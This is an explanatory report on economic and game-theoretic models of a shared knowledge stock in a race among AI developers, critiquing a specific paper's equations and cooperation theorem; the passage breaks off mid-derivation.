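# Modelling a shared stock of knowledge in an AI race

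## Knowledge, spillovers and the choice to share

Economists and game theorists model an AI race as a contest among developers, the companies or states ("labs" for short) that build advanced AI. Each developer has a capability T, a single number for how advanced its AI is. A developer does better as its own T rises and worse as its rivals' T rises. Some of these models add a shared stock of knowledge K, which holds whatever the developers have disclosed so far and which others can use. In those models, a developer decides how much effort to put into advancing its AI and whether to share what it has learned with its rivals.

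Developers may then free-ride, drawing on the stock without adding to it because they gain more that way. Sharing may speed up the race. An outsider, a developer that does not share, may fall behind or may benefit greatly from other developers' openness. Some economics of knowledge and a little game theory, both older than AI, provide most of what is needed to think about these possibilities.

### Why knowledge is hard to fence off

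In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) distinguished two properties of goods that people often confuse. A good is rival if one person's use of it stops another from using it. It is excludable if its owner can keep others out. A computer chip is rival, since one lab can't train on it while another lab is using it. A space in a shopping-centre car park is also rival, but it is hardly excludable, because policing it would cost more than it is worth.

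A design is not rival at all, since any number of firms could work from it at once and copying it costs almost nothing. Romer's example is a hard disk drive that takes 10,000 hours to engineer. To double its output, a firm needs a second factory and another hundred workers, but it does not need to design the drive again.

If competition pushed the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the revenue would cover the factory and the wages but not the design. So firms that pay for research must be able to keep at least part of the benefit to themselves. Romer calls technology a non-rival, partially excludable good. Because technology is non-rival, a developer that shares what it knows can still use it, but may lose the advantage of being the only one to know it.

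A spillover is the effect of one developer's research or disclosure on another that did not pay for it. Some spillovers are deliberate, but many are not. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at eleven American minimill firms (steelmakers that melt scrap) and found that suppliers who came to repair equipment noticed modifications and told others in the industry. Customers on plant tours noticed changes too. One firm kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years and earned an extra $140 a ton from it, until its production staff explained it to a competitor at a trade meeting. Still, the managers believed that they could restrict access if they wanted to, and one firm, Quanex, allowed no plant visits at all.

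Knowledge also leaks when people change jobs. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) reviews earlier research in which employees carry technical knowledge from firm to firm, and hypothesises that AI investments spill over in the same way. For this to happen, the receiving firm must find the right people and integrate what they know. Models can represent this with absorption, the fraction of the shared stock that a developer can use. A developer with low absorption gains little even from a stock that is open to everyone.

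### What a developer can share

A paper describes a method and its results, and code lets a reader run the method without rebuilding it. Weights are the numbers, set by training, that make up the finished model. They are called open weights if the developer lets anyone download them, and the developer cannot then recall the copies. Training also depends on knowing how to mix the data, which settings fail and what to do when a long run goes wrong. This knowledge is largely in the heads of staff. It is close to what von Hippel calls know-how, and is probably harder to share in full than papers, code or weights, even when a lab wants to.

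Most models reduce sharing to a single choice, s, which equals 1 if the developer discloses what it knows and 0 if it does not. Real labs rarely disclose everything or nothing. A lab may publish a paper and withhold the code, or release the weights and say little about the training data. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related objection to race models in which developers share a raw "amount" of information. It argues that knowledge cannot simply be handed over, because it consists of a body of evidence together with a framework for drawing inferences from it, and someone who receives only the evidence may not get far. The objection seems right, and it applies more to know-how than to weights, which anyone with the hardware can run.

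### Stock and flow

A flow is an amount per period, and a stock is the total accumulated so far. Suppose a lab discloses two units of knowledge a year for three years and then stops. The yearly flow is 2, 2, 2, 0. If none of the knowledge goes out of date, the stock is 2, 4, 6, 6 and stays at 6. Knowledge can be modelled as a stock because it outlives the person who produced it. Romer contrasts skills, which are lost when their owner dies, with scientific laws and software, which are not and can therefore accumulate without limit.

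*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) carries the shared stock of knowledge over from one period to the next, but recalculates the strength of the developers' joint security arrangements each period, based on who passes an audit. Knowledge therefore stays at its current level even if everyone stops sharing, whereas joint security drops to zero if everyone fails the audit.

The difference matters for free-riders and latecomers. A developer that joins after ten years of open publication can use the knowledge disclosed in that time without having contributed any. If a developer stops sharing, it cannot take back what it has already disclosed.

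### Two labs and one table

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play race games, each of two companies chooses in every round between a safe move that adds 1.0 to its progress and an unsafe one that adds 1.5. A company that ends behind gets no share of the final prize, and neither company's discoveries help the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two states choose between racing and pausing, and measures the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard. In this model, a state that does not win may still benefit from some spillovers. Neither model centres on a choice to share knowledge. The simplest illustration of that choice is a table that von Hippel devised to explain why steelmakers trade know-how with competitors.

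Two labs, A and B, have each discovered one thing that the other does not know. A piece of know-how is worth R to a lab if its rival has it too, and R + ΔR if its rival does not, so a lab loses ΔR by sharing. Von Hippel does not assign numbers to R and ΔR. With R = 3 and ΔR = 1, chosen only for illustration, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Lab B shares | Lab B keeps closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A shares | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 7 |
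| Lab A keeps closed | A gets 7, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If both labs share, each has two pieces of know-how, neither of them exclusive, and gets 3 + 3 = 6. If A keeps its piece closed while B shares, A has both pieces and its own is exclusive, so A gets 4 + 3 = 7. B has only its own piece, which A also has, and gets 3. If both keep closed, each has only its own piece, which is exclusive and worth 4.

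If B shares, A gets 7 by keeping closed and 6 by sharing. If B keeps closed, A gets 4 by keeping closed and 3 by sharing. Keeping closed is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning that it gives A more whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both keep closed and get 4 each, although both could have had 6. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no one gains by changing their own alone. A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, and the cell where one lab keeps closed while the other shares is the purest case of free-riding.

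Dominance is a stronger condition than equilibrium. A lab with a dominant choice needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) points out, whereas in most games a player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. With more than two options, a game can have a single equilibrium without any dominant choice.

The dilemma depends on R being larger than ΔR. If ΔR rises to 4, two closed labs get 7 each, against 6 each if both share, so they gain nothing by cooperating. Von Hippel thought he saw firms cross this threshold. Aerospace engineers told him that they freely swapped most know-how with rivals in normal times, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near, and resumed once somebody had won it. He says himself that this evidence is anecdotal. But a race with a large prize for whoever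 finishes ahead looks more like the run-up to a contract than like normal times, so a modeller who applies the table to AI should not assume that R is larger than ΔR.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a similar table for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a whole, in which racing is the dominant choice for both sides. The paper presents this picture in order to dispute it, and cautions that only the order of the numbers is meaningful. That is fair for a single round, but the sizes of the numbers also matter when the labs meet repeatedly.

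### Meeting again

Suppose the labs play a game with the same payoff table every period, with no known last period. Each lab weighs the future by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. A lab with δ = 0.9 is patient, while a lab with δ = 0.1 gives little weight to future payoffs.

Labs can now make their choices depend on what happened before. Under a trigger strategy, a lab cooperates until someone defects and never cooperates again after that. If B follows this strategy, A can share for ever and collect 6 each period, which is worth 6/(1 − δ) in today's terms. Or A can keep closed now, collect 7 once and get 4 in every later period, which is worth 7 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good when δ is 1/3 or more. In von Hippel's symbols the condition is δ ≥ ΔR/R (own calculation), so the more a lab loses by sharing, relative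 to what shared know-how is worth, the more patient it has to be. Cooperation in Young's model depends on a threshold of the same general form.

This assumes that B notices at once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that agree to slow down, where each firm can see its rival's internal capabilities only after a lag. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The same applies to sharing. If A could collect 7 for three periods before B reacted, the patience required would rise from 0.33 to about 0.69 (own calculation). Labs could plausibly withhold knowledge in secret, since outsiders can see what a lab publishes far more easily than what it holds back.

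A known end date makes sharing even harder to sustain. In the last round, staying closed can't lose a lab any future sharing, so both labs stay closed. Knowing this, they have no reason to share in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real people seldom behave this way in long games, except near the end. An uncertain end avoids the problem. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the race lasts at least five rounds and then stops with probability 0.2 after each one. A 0.8 chance of continuing works mathematically much like a discount factor of 0.8.

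Even with patient labs and quick detection, repetition makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. Two labs that never share are also in equilibrium, and the folk theorem, a family of results in game theory, shows that almost any amount of cooperation in between can be stable too. Under a trigger strategy, one misread signal also ends the sharing for good.

A stock of knowledge further complicates the threat of punishment. In the table, each round starts afresh, so a lab that defects loses the benefits of cooperation in the next period. When knowledge persists, the defector keeps what it has already learned and can still use an open pool. It loses only new additions, and that loss is small at first but grows over time.

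### Four decisions in every model of a shared stock

Anyone building a model of this kind must decide what goes into the stock, who can draw on it, how it helps them, and what the sharer loses by sharing. In each of the later cases, the results on free-riding, speed and outsiders come from these four decisions.

Knowledge can enter the shared stock through deliberate disclosure or unintended leakage. If it is disclosed, the modeller must specify how much each developer adds. One option, which Young uses, is to let the contribution grow with the sharer's capability at a feed rate β, the amount that one unit of a sharing developer's capability adds each period. Another is to count every sharer equally, which makes a laggard's openness as valuable as a leader's. The modeller must also choose whether old knowledge loses its value, and in a field that moves as fast as AI it is not obvious that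 it should last for ever.

In the two-lab table, the incentive to share depends on whether access is open to all or limited to members. If each lab can see the other's know-how only by disclosing its own, a lab that keeps closed gets 4 whatever the other does, and a lab that shares gets 6 if the other shares and 4 if not. Labs then gain nothing by free-riding, and sharing is never the worse choice (own calculation). The steelmakers von Hippel studied had a similar arrangement. Ten of the eleven firms reported trading know-how, and those he quotes insisted on reciprocity. He contrasts them with ironmasters in nineteenth-century Cleveland, in the north of England, who seem to have published their furnace designs for anyone to read, though he suspects that they held back the valuable parts. A members-only pool depends on keeping outsiders out, and leaks through staff or suppliers make it more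 like an open one.

The stock of knowledge may raise payoffs directly, as when a better-informed industry earns more, or it may raise research speed, so that every developer who draws on it gains capability faster. Sharing can directly speed up the race only if the stock raises research speed. The effect can then compound, because faster research produces more to disclose, which makes later research faster still.

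The sharer's loss is ΔR in von Hippel's table. Race models more often use a rivalry cost, written ξ (xi), which is what a developer loses for each unit of capability that a rival has. The loss from sharing can be zero or negative. Von Hippel mentions common technical standards, which can enlarge the market for everyone, and information about safety hazards, which chemical companies have reason to pass to their competitors. The loss also depends on what the stock does. If the stock raises only payoffs, a rival that draws on it becomes richer but no more capable, so sharing does not increase the sharer's rivalry cost. If the stock raises research speed, each disclosure makes rivals more capable and increases that cost.

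## A stock that rises with the capabilities of those who share

Young makes all four decisions in *Who's Driving?*, a paper about the race to build AGI. Young argues that the most immediate danger is the race itself, and compares the developers to passengers who fight over the steering wheel and crash before they arrive. Young uses the model to look for conditions under which the developers would cooperate.

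The preprint dates from January 2025, and its listing shows a second version dated 3 February 2026. The second version appears to be a different paper, *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, which proposes filtering a model's training data several times. It does not model a race, payoffs or a shared stock, so it does not change the January 2025 equations.

### Two laws and a payoff

Time runs in periods, numbered t, and s_i(t) is developer i's sharing choice in period t. In slightly simplified notation, the developer's capability changes like this:

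T_i(t+1) = T_i(t) + g + γ·s_i(t)

Here g is what the developer's own research adds in a period, and γ (gamma) is a sharing bonus, an extra gain in any period when the developer shares. The bonus depends only on whether the developer shares, not on how many rivals share or how much is in the stock.

The stock follows a second law:

K(t+1) = K(t) + β·Σ s_j(t)·T_j(t)

The sum runs over all developers, but a closed developer has s = 0 and contributes nothing. Each sharer adds its capability multiplied by the feed rate β, and nothing leaves the stock.

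In each period a developer receives a payoff:

U_i(t) = λ·T_i(t) + μ·K(t) + φ·s_i(t)·K(t) − ξ·Σ T_j(t) + security − costs

The sum here covers only the developer's rivals. The weight λ is the value of a unit of the developer's own capability, and μ is the value of a unit of the shared stock, which every developer receives whether it shares or not. The term with φ is a premium on the stock that only sharers receive, and the term with ξ is the rivalry cost. Security is the benefit of the joint arrangements that depend on who passes an audit. The costs do not depend on whether the developer shares.

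Developers add to the stock by deliberately disclosing what they know, and more capable developers add more. Anyone can draw on the stock, though those who share get more from each unit. The stock raises payoffs but does not change research speed. A developer loses nothing by sharing, and most of the results depend on this.

### Three labs over three periods

Suppose labs A, B and C start with capabilities of 10, 8 and 5, and each gains 1 a period from its own research. Let γ = 0.1, β = 0.05, μ = 0.5, φ = 0.1, λ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. The stock starts at 0. A and B share in every period, while C stays closed. These values are illustrative and are not Young's, and all the figures that follow from them are own calculations.

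| After period | T of A | T of B | T of C | Stock K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.1 | 9.1 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 7 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 11.3 | 8 | 3.03 |

The stock gains 0.05 × (10 + 8) = 0.90 in the first period. A and B each improve by 1.1 in that period, so the stock gains 0.05 × (11.1 + 9.1) = 1.01 in the second period and 1.12 in the third.

C's payoff in period 3, leaving out security and costs, is 4.60. C gets 8 from its own capability and 0.5 × 3.03 = 1.52 from the stock, and loses 0.2 × (13.3 + 11.3) = 4.92 because of its rivals.

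If C had shared from the start, its capability would be 8.3 and the stock would be 3.95. C would gain μ + φ = 0.6 from each unit of that stock. The loss to rivals would still be 4.92, since C's openness does not make A or B more capable. C would end up with 5.75.

If nobody shared, there would be no stock and no bonuses, and C would get 8 − 0.2 × 24 = 3.20. C therefore does better as an outsider than when nobody shares, and better still as a sharer.

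### Why free-riding does not pay

C does better if it shares, whatever A and B do, but the size of its gain depends on their choices. The next table gives C's payoff in period 3 for each combination of A's and B's choices.

| Who else shares | C stays closed | C shares | C's gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.20 | 4.05 | 0.85 |
| B only | 3.82 | 4.81 | 0.99 |
| A only | 3.97 | 4.99 | 1.02 |
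| A and B | 4.60 | 5.75 | 1.15 |

Sharing gives C the higher payoff in every row, so it is C's dominant choice, and the same holds for A and B. This follows from the equations alone. When a lab shares, its own capability rises by γ, the stock rises by β times its capability, and it collects the premium φ. Each of these effects raises the lab's payoff or leaves it unchanged, and sharing has no effect that lowers it.

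An outsider can use the stock without adding to it. In the example, C gets 1.52 from knowledge that A and B disclosed, but it would do better by sharing its own. In this model, a lab that stays closed is either making a mistake or has a reason that the payoff leaves out.

In von Hippel's two-lab table, a lab gave up ΔR by sharing what it knew. Young's payoff has no counterpart to ΔR, so the choice to share is not a prisoner's dilemma from the start. Young nevertheless presents the mechanisms as a way of turning a prisoner's dilemma into something better.

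The dominance result takes the rivals' choices as given. A lab might still stay closed if its openness led rivals to close, but they would have no reason to do this in the model, because closing would leave them worse off too.

The model also gives the leader, A, the stronger incentive to share. In the example, when everyone else shares, A gains 1.53 by sharing and C gains 1.15. A gains more because its disclosures over three periods add 1.67 to the stock K, while C's add 0.92. One would usually expect the leader to have the weaker incentive, since it has more exclusive knowledge to lose.

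Part of A's gain looks doubtful for another reason. Of the 1.53, 0.83 is A's μ share of the knowledge that A itself put into the stock. A already had that knowledge, and its own capability already counts in the λ term. A lab can benefit from sharing its ideas, for instance if others improve on them or adopt its tools as a standard, but the model does not describe such a channel. It gives every lab a benefit from the whole stock, including the lab's own part. If each lab received μ and φ only on what others had disclosed, the incentive to share would shrink but not disappear. C would still gain 0.60 by sharing, half of it from the bonus.

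### How much faster the race runs

The stock K does not appear in the law for capability. A and B would gain 1.1 a period whether the stock was 0 or, after fifty periods, about 180. The only acceleration comes from the bonus γ that each sharer earns by its own sharing.

In the example, this makes sharers 10% faster. After three periods, the three capabilities add up to 32.0 if nobody shares, 32.6 if A and B share, and 32.9 if all three do. The effect does not compound, because a lab's bonus in one period does not affect its bonus in the next. If all three labs share, the gaps between them stay the same.

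The bonus has no obvious interpretation. A lab that publishes might plausibly get corrections and suggestions from outside, or find it easier to hire, but both benefits would presumably depend on how many others read its work or on what they know, and γ depends on neither.

Even this small acceleration harms the other labs. In each period that a lab shares, its bonus raises its own payoff by 0.1 from then on and lowers each rival's by 0.02. With three labs sharing, each gains 0.1 from its own bonus and loses 0.04 to the other two. With seven, each would lose 0.12 to the other six, so the bonuses alone would leave every lab worse off, though each would still want its own. The bonuses therefore create a small race, which only the value of the stock outweighs.

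The danger of reckless speed motivates Young's paper, but only the security term in the payoff penalizes labs for how fast the field as a whole is moving. Otherwise, a lab minds its rivals' progress only because they are competitors, and would mind it just as much if the technology were perfectly safe.

In the equations, K does not affect research speed, which is hard to reconcile with Young's wish for labs to share weights and checkpoints (saved states of a model partway through training). A lab that receives the weights of a stronger model can run that model the same day. Yet in the equations, C could benefit from a pool fed by the weights of A, whose capability is 13.3, while its own capability stayed at 8. This might be a fair description of sharing papers on safety methods, but not of sharing weights.

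### Counting the same knowledge again

The stock law adds capability levels, not improvements. A lab at 10 that shares contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 in that period. If it then stops improving but keeps its sharing choice at 1, it still contributes 0.5 in every later period. Over the next ten periods it adds 5 units to the stock without learning anything new.

A stock of knowledge should grow when somebody discloses something it does not already contain. One way to model this is for each sharer to add β times its whole capability when it first shares, and afterwards only β times its improvement since the last period. With A and B sharing, the stock in the example would then be 0.90, 1.01 and 1.12 after one, two and three periods, instead of 0.90, 1.91 and 3.03. Nearly two thirds of the 3.03 comes from counting the same knowledge again.

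Adding levels, as the original law does, would be right if capability stood for the rate at which a lab produces new knowledge, since a lab twice as capable would then have twice as much to disclose each period. But such a lab should also improve faster itself, and in the example A and C both improve by 1 a period from their own research, although A starts out twice as capable as C. A defender of the law would have to explain why A's extra discoveries raise the common stock but not A's own capability.

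Capabilities rise linearly, and K adds them up again each period, so K grows roughly with the square of time. In the example, C stays closed throughout, but from period 28 onwards it would get more from the stock that A and B had built than from its own capability. The model has no depreciation to slow this growth, and Young's claim that the shared pool becomes more attractive as it ages depends partly on K growing this way.

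Even with this correction, C does better by sharing than by free-riding. With only new knowledge entering the stock, C's payoff in period 3 would be 3.64 if it stayed closed and 4.27 if it shared, a smaller gap than before.

### The lab that stays out

An outsider gains μK and loses only through the sharers' bonuses, which make its rivals slightly more capable. For C in period 3, the gain is 1.52 and the loss is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because A and B are each 0.3 ahead of where they would have been. C is therefore 1.40 better off than if nobody had shared, although A's lead over it grows from 5 to 5.3.

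Under the two laws, the outsider gains μβ times a sharer's capability each time that sharer discloses, and loses ξγ through the bonus. Over any stretch of periods, the outsider therefore comes out ahead if the sharers' average capability exceeds ξγ/(μβ), which is 0.8 with the example's values. A and B averaged 10.1 over the three periods, so C was never close to losing from their sharing. Their openness would have harmed C only if the rivalry cost had been above 2.5, which is more than twelve times its value in the example and two and a half times what C gets from a unit of its own capability.

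Latecomers gain even more relative to their size. Suppose a fourth lab, with a capability of 1, enters after ten periods of sharing by A and B. The stock is then 13.95 and is worth 6.98 to the newcomer, about seven times what it gets from its own capability. Young says the framework is underdeveloped on the entry of new developers, such as start-ups and rogue states, and is concerned that one of them might refuse to cooperate. Another gap is that the equations let a newcomer use the whole stock on its first day, as if absorption were 1 for every lab. In practice, a lab with a capability of 1 would probably use very little of what labs at 20 had disclosed.

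C's use of the stock does not harm A and B, because knowledge is non-rival and C's capability does not rise as a result. They would still like C to share, since its contributions would raise A's payoff in period 3 by 0.49. Their only reason to shut C out would therefore be to push it into contributing.

### The theorem on cooperation

Young's main formal result, Theorem 1, gives conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium for developers that are patient enough. In each period a developer chooses to cooperate or defect, but this choice appears in none of the equations. Capability depends on the developer's own research and on s, the stock depends on s and T, and the payoff depends on these and on security and costs. The equations therefore don't show what a defector gains.

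One can repair this by treating cooperation as sharing, which fits the central place Young gives to sharing weights. But then the theorem is unnecessary, because sharing is already dominant. If every lab shares in every period, whatever has happened before, no lab can gain by deviating, whether its δ is 0.1 or 0.9. In the equations, the choice to share therefore does not depend on the assumption that developers put long-term survival above short-term gains, which Young lists as the framework's most pressing limitation.

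Alternatively, cooperation could mean something like submitting to audits or pausing at an agreed milestone. That might well create a real dilemma, since pausing puts a lab at a disadvantage. The theorem would then be about restraint, and one would have to add the gain from breaking a pause to the payoff before testing any condition on it.

The theorem's conditions do not work together as a theorem about patience needs them to, whether ξ is read as a payoff or a loss. Under a trigger strategy, cooperation holds if δ ≥ (y − x)/(y − z), where x is the payoff per period from cooperating, y the payoff from a one-off defection and z the payoff per period of punishment (own calculation). If ξ is a payoff, the first and third conditions together already make cooperation better than defection within a single period, so y is below x, the threshold is negative and any δ will do. If ξ is a loss, as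 it is in the payoff function, the third condition alone yields the inequality that the proof relies on, and the remaining conditions add nothing to it.

The proof also relies on a result from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, for a different kind of game, in which players face the same stage game with the same payoffs for ever. With two players, any outcome that gives each more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it can arise in equilibrium if the players are patient enough. With more players, the result needs a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. In their example of a prisoner's dilemma, defection in every period is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 1/2, and cooperation becomes possible at 1/2.

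In Young's model the labs never face the same game twice, because the payoffs change as the stock and the labs' capabilities grow. This makes it a stochastic game, in which payoffs depend on a state that the players' actions can change. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, extended the folk theorem to some of these games. Their version requires a finite number of states and, roughly, that no single player can prevent any state from being reached again. Their proof follows the players' incentives until the state returns to its present value. In Young's model it never returns, because each lab's own research raises its capability in every period.

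This matters because a single deviation can permanently alter what the players can achieve when the state can change irreversibly. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that equilibria may then look very different from those of repeated games. In their extreme example, any one-shot game is also the first period of a stochastic game whose second state lasts forever. However patient the players are, they still treat the first period as a one-off. Fudenberg and Yamamoto also mention a model that does satisfy their condition, in which firms gain know-how by selling and lose it by forgetting. Letting knowledge in K go out of date would bring Young's model closer to satisfying the condition, but the model would not fully satisfy it while capabilities kept rising.

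The borrowed theorem also differs from Young's model in supposing that players observe one another's past actions, whereas Young assumes that the labs' monitoring is imperfect. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) covers the case in which players see only a public signal related to what the others did. Its central condition is that a deviation by one player must not look the same as a deviation by another, because otherwise the group can't tell whom to punish.

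We can check roughly when this would hold in Young's model. Suppose the labs could observe only the total added to the stock in each period. If A secretly withheld its knowledge in the first period, the total would fall short by 0.5, and if B did, by 0.4, so the size of the shortfall would identify the lab. If two labs were equally capable, their shortfalls would be identical and wouldn't show which one had withheld. Audits of individual labs, which are part of the framework, would remove this problem. Young concedes that audits can't catch everything, and gives the example of a lab that trains a small model below the detection threshold and scales it up quickly once a pause ends.

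Another question is what the labs would threaten. The simplest trigger strategy, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman, punishes a deviation by returning forever to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In von Hippel's table, both labs keep their research closed in that equilibrium, so returning to it hurts them, but in Young's equations everyone shares. If A and B responded to a defection by closing their research, each would do better by opening it again, so the threat would not be credible.

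The proof does not establish that cooperation would succeed in the model, though cooperation might still succeed. For sharing in particular, the proof is unnecessary.

### Whether one lab's openness encourages another's

Young also claims that the labs' choices reinforce one another, a property called supermodularity. In a supermodular game, each player's gain from doing more of something increases as the others do more of it. This property would explain how sharing might spread from a few labs to many, and Young relies on it to argue that network effects in the shared pool strengthen over time, so that a lab loses more and more by defecting.

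In the table of C's payoffs, C gains 0.85 by sharing when nobody else does and 1.15 when A and B both do, so the gain grows with participation. The difference of 0.30 is φ multiplied by the 3.03 units that A and B put into the stock. With φ set to zero, C gains 0.76 in every row, because neither the bonus γ nor the amount that C's disclosure adds to K depends on what others do. The claimed complementarity is therefore real, but it comes entirely from φ, an assumed premium for sharers.

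The meaning of φ is less clear. A sharer might understand the common stock better because its own work is in the same format, or it might have earlier access than outsiders. If φ represents some such advantage, its size relative to μ matters, because that ratio determines what share of the benefit a defector gives up. In the example, a lab that stops sharing keeps μ on every unit of the stock and loses only φ, which is a sixth of the total. The loss from defecting rises as the stock grows, as Young says, but the benefit the defector keeps rises five times as fast.

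Complementarity also matters less here than it would elsewhere. In a coordination game, sharing benefits a participant only if enough others share, so a group can get stuck with everyone closed, and reinforcement helps it start sharing. Young expects the mechanisms to turn the race into such a game. In the equations, however, the first lab to share gains even if no others do, so the labs can't get stuck. φ could play the role Young gives it only if sharing had some disadvantage.

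### The consortium and its tiers

Young's practical proposal is a tiered consortium whose members share weights and checkpoints with one another. Developers would also register their plans in advance and deploy systems in stages. Audits would check a sample of what they do, and breaking the rules would trigger automatic sanctions. In Young's view, the advantage of weights and checkpoints is that they are concrete. A lab has either supplied them or not, so nobody has to judge whether it is cooperating in spirit.

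A consortium with tiers implies that access to the stock depends on a developer's standing, but in the payoff function every developer gets μK. A simple way to reconcile the two in the model would be to give outsiders nothing from the stock and members the full 0.6 on each unit. In the example, C's payoff as an outsider would then fall from 4.60 to 3.08, slightly below the 3.20 it would get if nobody shared, because A and B would still have their bonuses. Its payoff as a member would remain 5.75, so C would lose 2.67 by staying out instead of 1.15.

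If C could use just 8% of the stock, through a lower tier, a leak or a hired engineer, it would be as well off as if everyone were closed, though it would still have a strong reason to join. A design with several tiers therefore has to balance drawing new members in gently against leaving outsiders with little.

Young accepts that a single consortium may be too much to hope for, and that an American and a Chinese bloc might each form their own. If A and B led separate pools and C joined neither, the pools would hold 1.67 and 1.37 units in period 3, instead of a common stock of 3.03. Each leader would gain less from sharing. The model adds no other penalty for the split, because its only measure of tension between the blocs is the rivalry cost that the labs already bear.

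The equations have less to do with the automatic sanctions than with any other part of the proposal. A fine or a loss of computing power would enter the payoff as a new term, and could deter a lab from secret training runs or from breaking a pause. It would be needed to make labs share only if sharing helped a rival to catch up, which it surely would if the pool included model weights.

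## What changes when the stock speeds up research

In Young's original equations, the shared stock raises what labs earn but not how fast they improve. Growth economists usually treat past knowledge as an input to research, so a larger stock makes the next discovery easier. They call the relation between research effort, existing knowledge and new knowledge a knowledge production function. If the race model includes such a function, the effects of sharing compound, and a closed lab can overtake the labs it learns from.

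### Past knowledge as an input

Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, wanted to measure how much research adds to economic output. In slightly changed notation, he wrote the output of firm i as:

Y_i = B · X_i^(1−c) · K_i^c · K_a^m

X_i stands for ordinary inputs such as labour and machines, K_i for the firm's own knowledge, and K_a for the industry's pool, which is the sum of every firm's K_i. B is a constant. If c is 0.1 and m is 0.05, a firm that doubles its own knowledge while the pool stays the same produces about 7% more. If all firms double theirs, each produces about 11% more, and the difference is the spillover (own calculation).

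A plain sum is too crude when firms or industries work on different things. Griliches proposed weighting each term by w_ij, the fraction of firm or industry j's knowledge that i borrows, and expected this fraction to shrink with the technological distance between them. He thought that makers of photographic equipment and of scientific instruments might learn a lot from each other even if they trade little. His weights are a version of absorption with a separate value for each pair.

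The pool in this formula raises output, much as the stock does in Young's payoff. Griliches added that it might also make a firm's own research more productive, and Romer built his theory of growth on that possibility. In Romer's model, a researcher with an amount H_j of human capital (roughly, years of training) and access to a portion A_j of all existing designs produces new designs at the rate q·H_j·A_j, where q is a constant. He then assumed that every researcher can use the whole stock, which gives:

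new designs per period = q · H · A

H is now the total human capital of all researchers. An engineer today invents more than an equally trained engineer did a century ago, because of the hundred years of solved problems now available to draw on. An inventor can stop others from making the patented product, but they can still study the patent. Disclosure is therefore automatic in Romer's model, whereas in a race model it is a choice.

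Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of q·H. Knowledge grows exponentially even with a fixed number of researchers, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. Romer admitted that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", since it follows from multiplying by A itself rather than by something that grows more slowly.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of industrialized economies contradicts the prediction about the number of researchers, and proposed a modified version of Romer's model. Economists usually write the modification, in its simplest form, with an exponent η (eta) below 1 on the existing stock:

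new designs per period = q · H · A^η

With η = 0.5, a stock four times as large only doubles what a researcher produces, so the growth rate of knowledge falls as the stock rises unless H rises too. The long-run growth rate no longer depends on the size of the research workforce. It equals the growth rate of H divided by 1 − η, so if the workforce grows by 2% a year, knowledge grows by 4% a year.

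Evidence from particular industries also points to diminishing returns. Charles I. Jones and three co-authors found that keeping up Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s (*Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, a web page of summaries of his work). That figure may not apply to methods for training AI.

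*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the multiplicative form for AI. It divides existing knowledge into public science, which includes papers and open weights, and knowledge that firms own, and multiplies human research effort by both. The paper also includes a source of growth that does not depend on the stock, in which firms record how experts solve problems and check results, then turn the records into training data. In a race model, too, it makes sense for only part of a lab's progress to depend on the stock.

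### What it takes to learn from others

Romer's assumption that every researcher can use everything is convenient but doubtful. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, assumed instead that firms do research partly in order to learn from competitors, universities and government labs. A simple way to write the idea is:

usable knowledge of firm i = M_i + θ(M_i) · (what others have made available)

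M_i is the firm's own research. θ is its absorption, the fraction of the shared stock it can use, which ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with M_i. A lab that does no research of its own can have access to the whole stock and get little from it.

Cohen and Levinthal showed that spillovers within an industry may encourage research, because a firm has to do some of its own to use what others find. Economists had generally expected firms to do less research when rivals could pick up the results for free. If Cohen and Levinthal are right, an open stock could speed up an AI race both by making each lab's effort more productive and by increasing that effort.

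### When disclosure compounds

The race model needs two changes. The model below, its values and all the figures calculated from it are this report's own, and neither Young nor any of the economists cited proposed the model.

T_i(t+1) = T_i(t) + a·(1 + κ·K_i(t))

K_i(t+1) = K_i(t) + β·Σ s_j(t)·T_j(t)

The sum runs over all labs except i. When the stock is empty, a lab gains an amount a each period from its own research. The new parameter κ (kappa) measures how much the stock speeds up research. With κ = 0.1, a stock of 10 doubles a lab's research speed. K_i is the stock available to lab i, which contains only what other labs have disclosed because a lab learns nothing from its own disclosures. The payoff no longer includes Young's sharing bonus or the direct benefit from the stock. It is λ times the lab's own capability minus ξ times the total capability of its rivals.

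Suppose that n equally capable labs all share. Once the stock is large, each lab gains roughly aκK a period, and its stock gains β(n − 1)T. If T and K both grow at a rate g, then gT = aκK and gK = β(n − 1)T. Substituting one into the other gives:

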